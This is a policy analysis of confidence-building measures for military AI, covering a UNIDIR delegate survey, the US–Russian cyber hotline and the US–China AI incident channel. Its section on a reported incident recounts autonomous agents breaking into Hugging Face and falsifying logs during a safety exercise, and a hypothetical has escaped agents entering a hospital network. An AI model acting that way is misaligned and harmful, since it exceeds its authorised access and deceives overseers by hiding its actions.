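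In late May 2024 UNIDIR held a closed workshop with delegates from all the UN's regional groups. Puscas had drawn up ten possible measures, some with two ways of carrying them out, which made sixteen options. The delegates scored each option from 1 (none) to 4 (high) on acceptability, meaning whether it was politically feasible, and on impact, meaning how much good it would do. These are the average scores, with the most acceptable options first.

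| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice on writing such strategies | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Bring experts together on AI and proliferation, and raise it in other disarmament bodies | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Share good practice on testing and evaluating AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Support unofficial exchanges between scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 |
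| Hold military-to-military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Hold military-to-military talks on uses other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Pay for training of experts who review whether weapons are lawful | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Strengthen national controls against proliferation | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Support civilian research on AI safety at home | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses, possibly including limits | 3.2 | 3.6 |
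| Hold expert talks on terms and standards for AI safety | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Publish general information on how the state reviews AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Set up a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

### How much the scores can show

The delegates gave almost all the options similar scores. Fourteen of the sixteen scored 3.0 ("moderate") or more for acceptability, and fourteen did so for impact. Many scores differ by only 0.1 or 0.2. If twenty people had voted, two of them could have raised an average by 0.1 by each scoring an option one point higher. UNIDIR does not report how many people voted or which countries they came from. Puscas calls the results illustrative and says a larger group might have answered differently.

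One of the clearer results is the low score for a new UN expert group, 1.2 points below the highest-rated measure. Puscas suggests that delegates feared duplicating other talks and that small delegations lacked the staff for more meetings. One view at the workshop was that governments should avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". Some delegates still rated the idea of new international bodies highly.

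National AI strategies ranked first for acceptability, probably because they commit a government to so little. A state could write one without mentioning its army. Puscas regards published defence strategies as an early form of CBM, but notes that strategies do not by themselves build trust between adversaries, open a channel between them or settle how to handle an incident. They are therefore among the least useful measures after a drone has crossed a border.

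Delegates expected the most good from agreed principles for high-risk uses, which could include promises not to use AI for certain purposes. Puscas thinks delegates found these principles less acceptable because they imply a commitment. That is plausible, but the principles' score of 3.2 is close to the average for all sixteen options, so the survey is weak evidence that states reject restraint. The failure of the June 2026 meeting in Geneva to agree on even a voluntary pledge about decisions to kill people is better evidence, because a delegate can call such a pledge moderately acceptable in a closed room without consequence.

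Averages are also a poor guide to what states would adopt by consensus. An option scores 3.0 whether every delegate rates it 3 (moderately acceptable) or half rate it 4 and half rate it 2. The survey counted every delegate equally, including any from states with little military AI to disclose. It also took place before the United States turned against the General Assembly's work on military AI.

Disputes elsewhere probably affected some answers. Puscas suggests that states seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons may see a code of conduct as a threat to their position, even if they think the code would be useful.

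### Sharing practices or sharing facts

Before an army adopts a new weapon, its lawyers are supposed to check whether international law permits it. UNIDIR asked delegates about two ways to promote these reviews for AI weapons. Paying to train other countries' reviewers scored 3.3 for acceptability, while publishing general information about one's own reviews scored 3.0. Puscas infers that states may be less inclined to share information about their own processes. Sharing good practice on testing scored higher, at 3.5, which fits this pattern because a state can recommend a testing method without disclosing how its own software performed.

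This reading is reasonable but uncertain. The gap on legal reviews is only 0.3, and training may appeal to delegates whose countries would receive it. Military talks on doctrine and rules of engagement scored 3.4, even though they would require participating armies to explain something about how their own forces behave. Delegates may have been more comfortable with those talks because they would be private.

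None of the sixteen options would have a state disclose facts about a particular system, such as its error rate or the conditions in which it fails. The option on legal reviews covers only the steps and the departments involved, and expressly protects sensitive information. The survey therefore can't show how much states would resist disclosing such facts. The UN's cyber talks are a better guide to that, and openness about capabilities won little support there.

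The list also omits a hotline or network of contact points for AI incidents, although contact points are the measure that states have carried out most fully in cyberspace. Some delegates raised incident reporting in the discussion, along with a way to signal that a system was behaving unexpectedly, but neither was among the options they scored.

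## The US–Russian cyber hotline and the US–China channel for AI incidents

The measures that delegates scored at UNIDIR's workshop did not include a hotline, but the United States has set up a channel with Russia for cyber incidents and has agreed to set one up with China for AI incidents. Two governments can agree on a channel without the consent of the 57 states in the OSCE or the 193 in the UN. The United States, Russia and China also have the most reason to want one, because a misread incident between nuclear powers could do the most damage.

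### Three links with Moscow

Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced the US–Russian arrangement on 17 June 2013, at a G8 summit in Northern Ireland. It consisted of three links.

The most technical of them linked the two countries' national computer emergency response teams. The teams were to exchange information about malicious software that seemed to come from the other country's territory, so that each could block it.

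The two governments would send formal questions about a serious incident through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to create in the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. Officers at the centers exchange messages around the clock, and these were originally about missiles. War on the Rocks (2026) describes the centers as an outgrowth of the 1963 hotline. For a crisis already under way, the governments added a secure telephone line between the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

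If engineers at an American power company found malicious software controlled from a server near Moscow, the US response team could send its Russian counterpart the server's address and a description of the code. The State Department could ask through the centres whether the Russian government knew anything about it. If the power failed, the two senior officials could talk immediately. The UN directory lists technical and diplomatic contacts for the first two steps, but it has no line between named senior officials.

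The arrangement needed few new resources because it used centres that already had staff, secure equipment and 25 years of practice. Like the OSCE and UN measures, it required neither government to disclose anything about its cyber units.

### The message of 31 October 2016

The hotline's one well-known use came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election. According to War on the Rocks, Obama used it to warn Putin about cyber-enabled interference in the vote. The message reportedly went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers rather than by telephone.

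The episode shows that the link still worked after Russia's annexation of Crimea had damaged relations, and that an American president thought it worth using. A warning sent this way also reaches the other government without forcing it to respond in public.

There is much less reason to think the message changed what Russia did. Obama had already confronted Putin at a summit in China in September, and he later said that the United States had seen no further tampering with the election process after that. If he was right, any change came weeks before the October message. Meanwhile, WikiLeaks kept publishing emails stolen from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign until the eve of the vote.

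The message was also a poor test of what the arrangement was for. US intelligence agencies had publicly blamed Russia on 7 October, so Washington was not asking who was responsible. Unlike in the 1967 hotline messages about the US fleet, it was telling a government to stop doing something deliberate. It is not publicly known whether the channel could clear up a false suspicion, and governments may have used it on other occasions without saying so.

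### From nuclear weapons to AI incidents

US and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The article argues that Washington saw the talks mainly as a way to manage risk, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated earlier talks on climate.

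That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is close to one of the promises that Horowitz and Scharre suggested in 2021. The statement includes no means of verification and covers only the decision itself. A president could keep complete control of the launch order and still give it because an AI system had misread satellite data. War on the Rocks adds that some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, have leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises. An adviser who relied on such a model would influence the decision even though the president made it.

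The statement did not commit the next administration to supporting the idea in other settings, and in December 2025 the United States voted against the General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command systems.

Official AI talks then lapsed for two years, a gap that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called remarkable given the pace of AI development. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to resume them when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Progress was slow. In mid-September, a week before Xi's state visit to Washington, the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) described Trump's team as divided over whether to negotiate with China at all. Top US officials doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement.

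The US proposal avoided that objection. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, US officials suggested a dialogue through which each government would notify the other of AI-related national security incidents. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The scheme would not limit either country's AI, so there would be no limit to verify, but each government would still have to decide whether a particular notification was true.

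China's Commerce Ministry described this round as the first AI dialogue between the two governments under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's visit followed on 23–25 September.

### Two accounts of one agreement

The two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both passages, which differ in several places.

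| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Status** | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The most conspicuous difference, that the US says "super intelligence" where China says "AI", probably matters least. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration simply uses "super intelligence" in its place. Researchers usually reserve the word for systems far more capable than people, and if the administration meant it that way, the channel would cover hardly anything that exists today. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the new wording, according to The Straits Times' *What to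 expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said that China "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports, and kept writing "AI".

In the cyber talks, "information security" and "cybersecurity" stand for different ideas of what governments should control. Here the two governments seem to mean the same technology by their different labels. A government could still use the labels later to avoid reporting a failure in an ordinary drone, by arguing that the drone was not superintelligent.

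More seriously, neither account's passage defines an incident, mentions military AI or says who will operate the channel. The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting goes further on principle. According to War on the Rocks, it committed the two countries to prevent the misuse of AI together and said that humans must keep control of AI.

The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). This memorandum may matter more to the armed forces than the AI channel, but the Chinese statement gave few details about it and did not connect it to AI.

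Washington thus agreed to talks with Beijing within a year of refusing similar ones at the UN. One reason may be that Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation" of AI, and a channel with one rival involves no global body. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests in The Straits Times that Trump is also able to approve the talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead.

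### What November produced

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Horowitz and Scharre proposed that armies share test methods in a similar way, though Bessent did not mention weapons when discussing the exchange.

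Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions no channel. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

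Bessent went further in a television interview that day, saying that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would extend the 2024 principle from nuclear weapons to all major military operations. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. China is not known to have confirmed it.

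The promise is vague even if both governments mean it. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, asks whether it would be enough for a person to approve a whole operation, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. The word "major" is also a problem. Neither government is likely to let software start a war on purpose. The likelier danger is that an uncrewed boat fires on another boat during a routine patrol, which nobody would have planned as a major operation.

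The dialogue that the governments had promised for November was a separate meeting. United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that they had set it for 27 November and were preparing for it through the trade consultations. Three days before that date, Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that later talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. As of 5 December 2026, neither government is known to have announced that the meeting took place or that it produced anything, and there is no public sign that the channel is working.

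### A reported incident and an imagined one

Commentators most often mention an incident that took place during a safety exercise. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts both events, citing Reuters for the first. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

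In a hypothetical scenario, an American company loses control of several hundred AI agents during a test. Late on a Saturday, some of them enter the network of a large hospital in Chengdu, copy patient records and shut down the admissions system. Staff trace the traffic to servers in the United States. To China's security services, this looks like an American intelligence operation against critical infrastructure.

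The governments would need to decide beforehand what counts as an incident. Chan thinks they would focus on serious physical or economic harm, and gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that closes a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would expect an agent's unauthorised access to a website to trigger a notification. The Chengdu case meets both standards once the admissions system fails. Chan's standard might not cover the hours before that, when the agents were only copying records and a warning would have been most useful.

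Governments also have to decide whether deliberate acts belong on the list. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from attacks that use AI. A government can report an accident by its own company, though doing so may be embarrassing. It will not use the channel to announce its own attack, so if the list included attacks, governments would mostly use it to make complaints, as happened with the US–Russian link in 2016.

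Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out what Beijing might want from the November round of US–China AI talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the round to settle what counts as a major risk, which events governments must report, how quickly and with what information, and how to deal with a government that fails to report. The last demand goes further than anything in the OSCE or UN measures, under which a state can ignore a request without breaking a commitment.

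The American official on duty cannot warn Beijing about agents that the government doesn't know about. Triolo therefore thinks that both countries first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to their own authorities. Otherwise Washington might learn of the Chengdu intrusion from Beijing, and its first reply would be that it knew nothing, which would be true but would sound like a denial.

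The person who answers also has to understand the message. Triolo proposes dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the countries' existing AI safety institutions. Sisson adds that an incident touching nuclear command systems should reach the leaders quickly, so the staff would need a way to bypass the usual layers of officials. The 2013 US–Russian arrangement got its permanent staff by using the nuclear centres. Its telephone line was more fragile, since the American end was the White House cybersecurity coordinator, a post the White House abolished in 2018.

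The AI channel does not yet have a comparable institutional base. Bessent and He, who lead the dialogue, are economic officials, and the talks take place under the trade consultations. In September the two governments extended their trade truce only until January 2027, according to Mint. If the truce collapsed, the AI talks could stop just when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

Beijing would have reason to doubt an American official who said that the agents had escaped from a test, because an intelligence service caught in the act would say the same. Company logs would normally be the best evidence, but the agents in the real Hugging Face case had falsified theirs. Even an honest company might not be able to prove what had happened, and China could reasonably suspect that Americans had edited the records.

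Washington would do better to offer something the Chinese could check themselves. It could list the addresses the agents were operating from and announce that the company would shut down all the agents at 3 a.m. If the traffic in Chengdu stopped then, the hospital's own engineers would see it. This would limit the damage and show that the channel led to someone with control over the agents, though it would not prove the intrusion was an accident, since a spy agency can also switch off its tools. Naming American victims of the same agents would help too.

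The timing of the warning would probably persuade Beijing more than any of this. If Washington sent it before the hospital noticed anything, it would be revealing what an attacker most needs to hide, but a warning sent two days after China complained would do little to persuade Beijing.

A government that used the channel to blame an accident on escaped agents might be believed once, but not if its agents kept escaping into hospitals and power companies. The same evidence would have to pass between companies that guard their models closely. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods depends on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

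### Warnings, questions and weapons

As Bessent describes it, the channel is for warnings. The 2013 arrangement also let a government ask questions, which in some AI incidents matters more than giving warnings. War on the Rocks reports that in the spring of 2026, during the US military operation against Iran, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China. In a case like this, the government with the faulty software does not know it has anything to warn about, because its officials believe the report. The other government cannot warn them, because it has not seen the report. It could help for an American officer to call a Chinese one, ask whether what the report describes is really happening, and have some reason to trust the answer.

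Weapon failures would fit the AI channel badly. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends a standing dialogue among military and civilian experts in technology, industry and cybersecurity, who would agree on shared definitions and notification procedures and jointly review each incident. For military AI in the physical world, however, it recommends adapting existing defence channels, such as the Defense Telephone Link, so that an officer who already handles encounters between warships would also deal with an uncrewed boat that came too close.

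Their model is the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which covers encounters at sea and in the air. They conclude from its history that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both see some practical value in the talks. The agreement did not end the incidents, so its record is evidence only that the two sides will keep talking.

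Dividing the work this way makes sense for the first hour after a collision or a shot, when the main task is to stop more boats from joining in. It works less well the next morning, because a naval officer can say whether anyone ordered the boat to fire, but explaining why the software fired takes an engineer with access to its records. A joint review would need both the engineer and the records, and the Chinese side would want to see the records for reasons unrelated to the accident.

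Some Chinese specialists share these concerns. One, quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China, warns that other governments could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She calls a sweeping framework between the United States and China "unrealistic" and prefers narrow steps, including a channel for incidents and exercises based on hypothetical crises. The two governments could hold an exercise on something like the Chengdu case before agreeing on how to define an incident, and it would take a few days of officials' time.

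## Arguments about extending the cyber measures to military AI

OSCE states already hold joint exercises on fictional cyber incidents, and they could do the same for AI accidents. They could also adapt their contact points, consultations, lists of terms and exchanges of strategies. Disagreement is usually about whether these practices would work for military AI or whether they would reduce the dangers that matter.

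In Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance*, Melanie Sisson separates measures that make an AI-powered military crisis less likely from measures that limit the damage once one has begun. The cyber practices mostly limit damage.

| Cyber practice | Version for military AI | What it could do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact points | An office that answers messages about AI malfunctions | Get an explanation to the other side quickly | Whether the explanation is true |
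| Shared strategies | Rules on who may approve targets that software proposes | Make a force's behaviour easier to predict | Whether the force follows the rules |
| Lists of terms | Each state's definition of "autonomous" or "human control" | Show negotiators where they mean different things | Which definition applies |
| Consultations | Private talks after a drone strays across a border | Delay a public accusation | Whether the other side answers |
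| Exercises | Rehearsals of an AI accident | Expose gaps, such as an official who lacks authority to reply | How the software would behave |

None of the five would make a targeting model more accurate, but they help a government interpret another government's errors. Xiao's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* repeats Sisson's admission that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely any kind of AI crisis is. This makes it hard to design a measure for the most dangerous case and strengthens the argument for contact points, which are useful whatever the incident. Delegations in the UN's Open-ended Working Group called contact points a prerequisite for many other cyber CBMs.

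### The case for extension

Outsiders can see very little of either cyber capabilities or military AI. Puscas writes that this is why self-reporting is the cornerstone of multilateral work on cyberspace. According to journalists' accounts cited in *Trust by Design?*, some Israeli operators in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target that their software recommended, often only to confirm that the person was male. Israel has not disclosed its procedures, so outsiders cannot tell how typical this was. The paper proposes that states share information on time pressure, operator training and safeguards. A foreign government could hardly get this information except from the army concerned, and could not easily check it.

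Supporters also point to outer space, where states adopted CBMs before they had agreed on a definition of a space weapon or made full military use of space. This argument is strong for contact points and consultations, since a government can call another about a stray drone without classifying it. It is much weaker for measures like Egel's register of autonomous weapons, because each state would have to decide what to list.

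Another advantage is that the measures can start small and grow. Puscas suggests beginning with a single-purpose measure, such as a way to report AI incidents, and adding other kinds of cooperation later. *Trust by Design?* proposes voluntary yearly reports on doctrine, types of system and safety measures, perhaps in a UN registry that would also record near misses. The UN's cyber directory supports this argument, because states accepted test messages and simulation exercises once the directory existed. But these additions were procedural, and neither the UN nor the OSCE has moved on to military capabilities.

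The strongest historical argument for extending the measures is that CBMs can outlast treaties. *Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) describes them as what governments use when arms control is out of reach but both sides fear an accidental war. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) notes that Russia kept notifying the United States of missile launches during its invasion of Ukraine.

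Russia did stop its Vienna Document exchanges, however, so not every measure continues during periods of rivalry. Russia probably kept sending launch notices because they reduce the risk that Washington will mistake a test for an attack, whereas the Vienna data mostly benefit the recipients. A message that a drone has gone off course would protect the sender in the same way as a launch notice, while a yearly report on military AI would mostly benefit the recipients, like the Vienna data.

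Some Chinese specialists have supported the idea in principle. South China Morning Post's *US and China can show world leadership by safeguarding military AI* quotes a 2019 article in which Zhu Qichao and Long Kun urged the US and China to clarify the boundaries of AI weapons and prevent AI from escalating a conflict. CNAS (2026) considers military AI the most tractable AI topic for Washington and Beijing, because both want to avoid unintended escalation. It says talks can, at best, help prevent AI from setting off crises and help leaders stop one that is getting worse.

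### Who would answer

At a 2021 panel, transcribed in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Michael Horowitz explained his doubts about formal arms control for AI by saying that "it's not like we had arms control for electricity." He favoured CBMs instead, but AI's range of uses makes those harder too. Shoker and colleagues point out that developers can adapt one general model to summarise reports, label satellite images or select targets. An observer who knows that an army has the model therefore knows little about what the army will do with it.

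The cyber measures also had people ready to carry them out, because computer emergency response teams had applied common technical standards for some time before diplomats took up the subject. Military AI has no equivalent. A failure might occur in a drone's navigation, a supply program or an intelligence summary, and the people who understand these systems work for different services and companies. If a state named a single "AI contact", that person might have to spend the first hours of a crisis finding out whom to ask.

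The best reply is that states do not need a new community, because AI usually fails inside a ship, aircraft or other system that already has one. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) recommends attaching new rules to existing ones. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it, and the drone was lost. According to the article, the manoeuvres would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The navies and air forces that apply that agreement could extend it to uncrewed craft, whatever kind of AI is on board.

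This works for moving objects that radar can track. The objection still holds for software that advises commanders, because no naval or air-traffic office handles faulty summaries like the false intelligence report that nearly led to a US–Chinese war in the spring of 2026.

Companies complicate the matter further. Romansky observes that private firms lead AI development, which makes it harder to judge how advanced a given state is. In the regional consultations described in UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), officials and experts said that buyers need to understand what information companies can provide about testing and data. They also worried that a supplier might sell the same capability to an adversary. Shoker and colleagues want the companies to take part in the discussions. Two of the four worked for OpenAI, which would presumably be included, but it is hard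 to see how governments could discuss these models without their makers.

Procurement contracts may matter more than seats at the talks. UNIDIR asked participants in the consultations to play officials buying three AI systems in a hurry, and to choose three of ten conditions for each purchase. Full access to pre-deployment information, including training data and test protocols, was among the most popular choices for all three systems. An army must obtain this information before it can decide how much to disclose to others, including a neighbour it wants to reassure.

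### Faster than a message

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai warns in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. According to the 2024 article in War on the Rocks, navies also face pressure to strike early, because the side that attacks effectively first in missile warfare usually wins. Software that speeds up decisions would leave even less time to question them. Under the rules of the UN's cyber directory, contacts have 48 hours to answer a test message, and two fleets could fight a battle in that time.

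Jiang nevertheless recommends a military hotline for AI incidents, and he is right to. Software may fire within seconds, but governments usually take hours to decide how to respond, and a message can still reach them in that time. A contact point could not stop the first exchange of fire, but the objection is a much weaker reason to doubt that it could prevent a second.

States would need to build the agreement into the machines to cover the first seconds. One proposal in the 2024 article is a standard signal that shows when an uncrewed craft is out of its operators' control. A captain who received it could steer away from an approaching boat instead of sinking it. Because an attacker could fake the signal, the captain should treat it only as a reason to wait while the boat is still at a safe distance.

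Scenario exercises used for the same article suggested that CBMs may not work in a full-blown crisis. Political conditions may be an even bigger obstacle. According to the article, Beijing sees military communication links as a reward for less hostile American behaviour, and deliberately lets the perceived risk rise to discourage US operations near China. The channel for AI incidents that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 does not refute this, because they agreed on it during a state visit and it is not yet clear whether China will answer after a quarrel.

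### Talks that lead nowhere

According to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, negotiating CBMs can become an end in itself and distract governments from the practical security benefits. The 2024 article adds that negotiations can use up trust, and lists reasons agreements fail afterwards, including vague drafting, fading interest and selective compliance. States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons worry that their opponents will offer CBMs instead.

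Kerstin Vignard, who led UNIDIR's support for the UN cyber negotiations, gave the usual reply at the 2021 panel. She agreed that researchers should work on ways to verify agreements, but said that governments could not delay practical steps until then, because the wait would last years. She was right about the wait, since more than five years later the UN talks on autonomous weapons have just been extended by another two years. But governments have not agreed on CBMs for military AI at the UN in that time either.

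It is hard to find a clear case of CBMs delaying a treaty that states would otherwise have signed. A milder problem arose in outer space, where governments took so long to work out how to carry out their measures that companies developed their own best practices to protect their investments. The risk of delaying a treaty is smallest for measures that produce something definite. An official can name a contact in an afternoon without committing the government to any position on a treaty, whereas a working group on "trust in military AI" could occupy the same few delegates who would have to negotiate one.

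When a state drops even a weak measure, that can be a warning. Russia dropped the Vienna Document's inspections a month before it invaded Ukraine, though the pandemic made that signal ambiguous. If a government had regularly answered messages about its drones and then abruptly stopped, the signal would be clearer.

### Checking a claim about software

The most serious objection is that measures without technical content may reassure governments without informing them. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because otherwise two countries could use the same words for very different degrees of autonomy, and each would believe that the other had promised more than it had. Simple errors can also undermine reassurance. Puscas reports that states sometimes submit wrong information in their biological declarations because they are short of time or their agencies have not coordinated.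 A declaration that contradicts what is publicly known creates the doubt that declarations are supposed to remove.

Checking what a state says about its AI is difficult. Founders Pledge notes that a remotely piloted aircraft and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, which nobody can verify from a distance. Many remotely piloted aircraft will probably also have some autonomy for when an enemy jams their radio link, so the same drone could be both. Inspecting the software does not settle the matter either. Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained at the 2021 panel that the most advanced systems consist of millions or billions of numbers, and that reading them does not reveal why a system did something. An army can also replace the software the day after an inspection.

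One response is to accept unverified promises. Horowitz cited the Biological Weapons Convention, which helped establish a strong norm although it has no inspectorate. But he also thought the lack of verification had probably made violations more likely. Toner described a more technical response, in which a computer checks a property of a system and reports only the result. She compared it to an airport sniffer dog, which lets an officer learn about a suitcase without opening it. In 2021 she presented this as a research problem for the coming years.

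### An air-defence system at four levels of disclosure

How much these difficulties matter depends on what a state discloses. Suppose an army places an air-defence battery near a border, and the country on the other side fears that the battery will shoot down one of its airliners. The battery's software sorts radar tracks into airliners, military aircraft, drones and missiles, and the crew has about a minute to accept or reject each label. Foreign Policy's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) notes that shipboard defences, unlike US and Chinese nuclear command systems, do not require a human decision.

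The army could disclose four increasingly revealing things. The figures are invented.

| Level | What the army discloses | What the neighbour learns | What the army loses | Can the neighbour check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **That it tests** | "We test the software before we use it" | Almost nothing, except that the battery uses AI | Almost nothing | No, and one afternoon of testing would make the statement true |
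| **How it tests** | Before each update, a separate unit replays recorded flights, including airliners that are off course or have a dead transponder | Whether the army has thought about its airliners | A little, because an attacker can look for gaps in the list | Partly, by watching a test or asking for dated records after an accident |
| **The results** | The software labels 1 airliner in 10,000 as hostile, or 1 in 200 if the transponder is dead, and misses 1 low-flying missile in 10 | Which of its flights are in danger | A guide to the battery's weaknesses | No, because the labels never leave the battery |
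| **Access for outsiders** | Foreign experts run their own recorded flights through the software | Error rates that it has measured itself | Perhaps weaknesses that the army did not know about | Yes for the copy they test, but not for the one in the battery next week |

Applied to this battery, the cyber measures would reach only the first level or the early part of the second. A state could describe its testing policy in a strategy paper and name an office to call.

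At the second level, the neighbour gets something it can use. The case it fears most is an airliner whose transponder, which broadcasts the aircraft's identity, fails near the border. If the army's list includes that case, the army's engineers have at least looked for the problem. A false list would be risky for the army, because the test unit and the supplier would know it was false. The army might even want the neighbour to copy its method, since the neighbour's own batteries could shoot down the army's aircraft. Toner mentioned a precedent from the Cold War. By her account, the United States gave the Soviet Union the technology that stops unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon, because both sides were safer if the other's weapons had it.

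The neighbour needs to know only how often the software mistakes an airliner for an enemy, whereas an attacker wants to know how often it misses a missile. The army could therefore publish the error rates for airliners and keep the rest of the results secret. Airlines could then turn back any flight on that route whose transponder fails. But if the published rates show that a working transponder almost guarantees the label "airliner", an attacker may fit one to a missile.

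For this reason, one argument for sharing test results is weaker for weapons than for general models. Shoker and colleagues write that test results can make a model's abilities more transparent with less risk of revealing how its developers built it. That is true, but an attacker does not need to know how the developers built the battery's software. The information that must stay secret is how the software behaves, which test results can reveal.

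Their other, better argument is that a state's claim of a malfunction is more credible if it disclosed the flaw before the accident. Suppose an army's battery fired on an airliner with a dead transponder. If the army had published the 1 in 200 figure a year earlier, the neighbour would have a reason to believe that the software was to blame. A government could abuse this by announcing a flaw and later using it as an excuse for a deliberate shot. The excuse would be weak, though, because the neighbour would ask why the army had not repaired a fault it knew about.

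Access comes closest to solving the verification problem, and the amount of testing it would take can be calculated. To be 95 per cent confident that an error rate is no higher than 1 in *N*, testers need about 3 × *N* trials without an error. Confirming the rate of 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 recorded airliner flights, which a computer could replay fairly quickly. For airliners with dead transponders, 600 flights would be enough, but the neighbour might not have that many recordings. The result would also apply only to flights like those in the sample. Shoker and colleagues likewise say that testers of large models cannot ask enough questions to reveal everything the models can do.

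States are unlikely to open their software to rivals, since many hesitate to open it even to reviewers they choose themselves. In UNIDIR's purchasing exercise, regular audits by an independent third party received few votes in every region. Participants valued outside expertise but worried about confidentiality. They suggested careful vetting, reviews by parliaments or other government bodies, and technical means of protecting secrets. Toner's sniffer dog would be one such means. Participants from Europe and North America were more open to outside reviews than those from West Asia and the Middle East, who gave them almost no votes. The votes were about safeguards for the buyer, so the same officials would probably be less willing to let a neighbouring state's engineers inspect their software.

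The army operating this battery could also make a less sensitive disclosure, one that appears on neither the cyber lists nor the table. Without revealing an error rate, it could tell its neighbour how aircraft can be recognised as harmless, for instance by keeping transponders on, staying above a certain height and following published routes. Each day that the neighbour's airliners flew past the battery unharmed would give the neighbour weak evidence that the army was keeping its promise.

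### The same four levels for a cyber tool

Suppose an army has a program that can shut down the controls of a foreign power station. If the army says that it tests its attack tools, it admits to having some. If it says that it tests them on copies of a particular brand of control software, it warns every power company that uses the brand. If it publishes which versions the program can break into, the manufacturer can repair them, which makes the program useless. Giving outsiders access to the program would give them the weapon.

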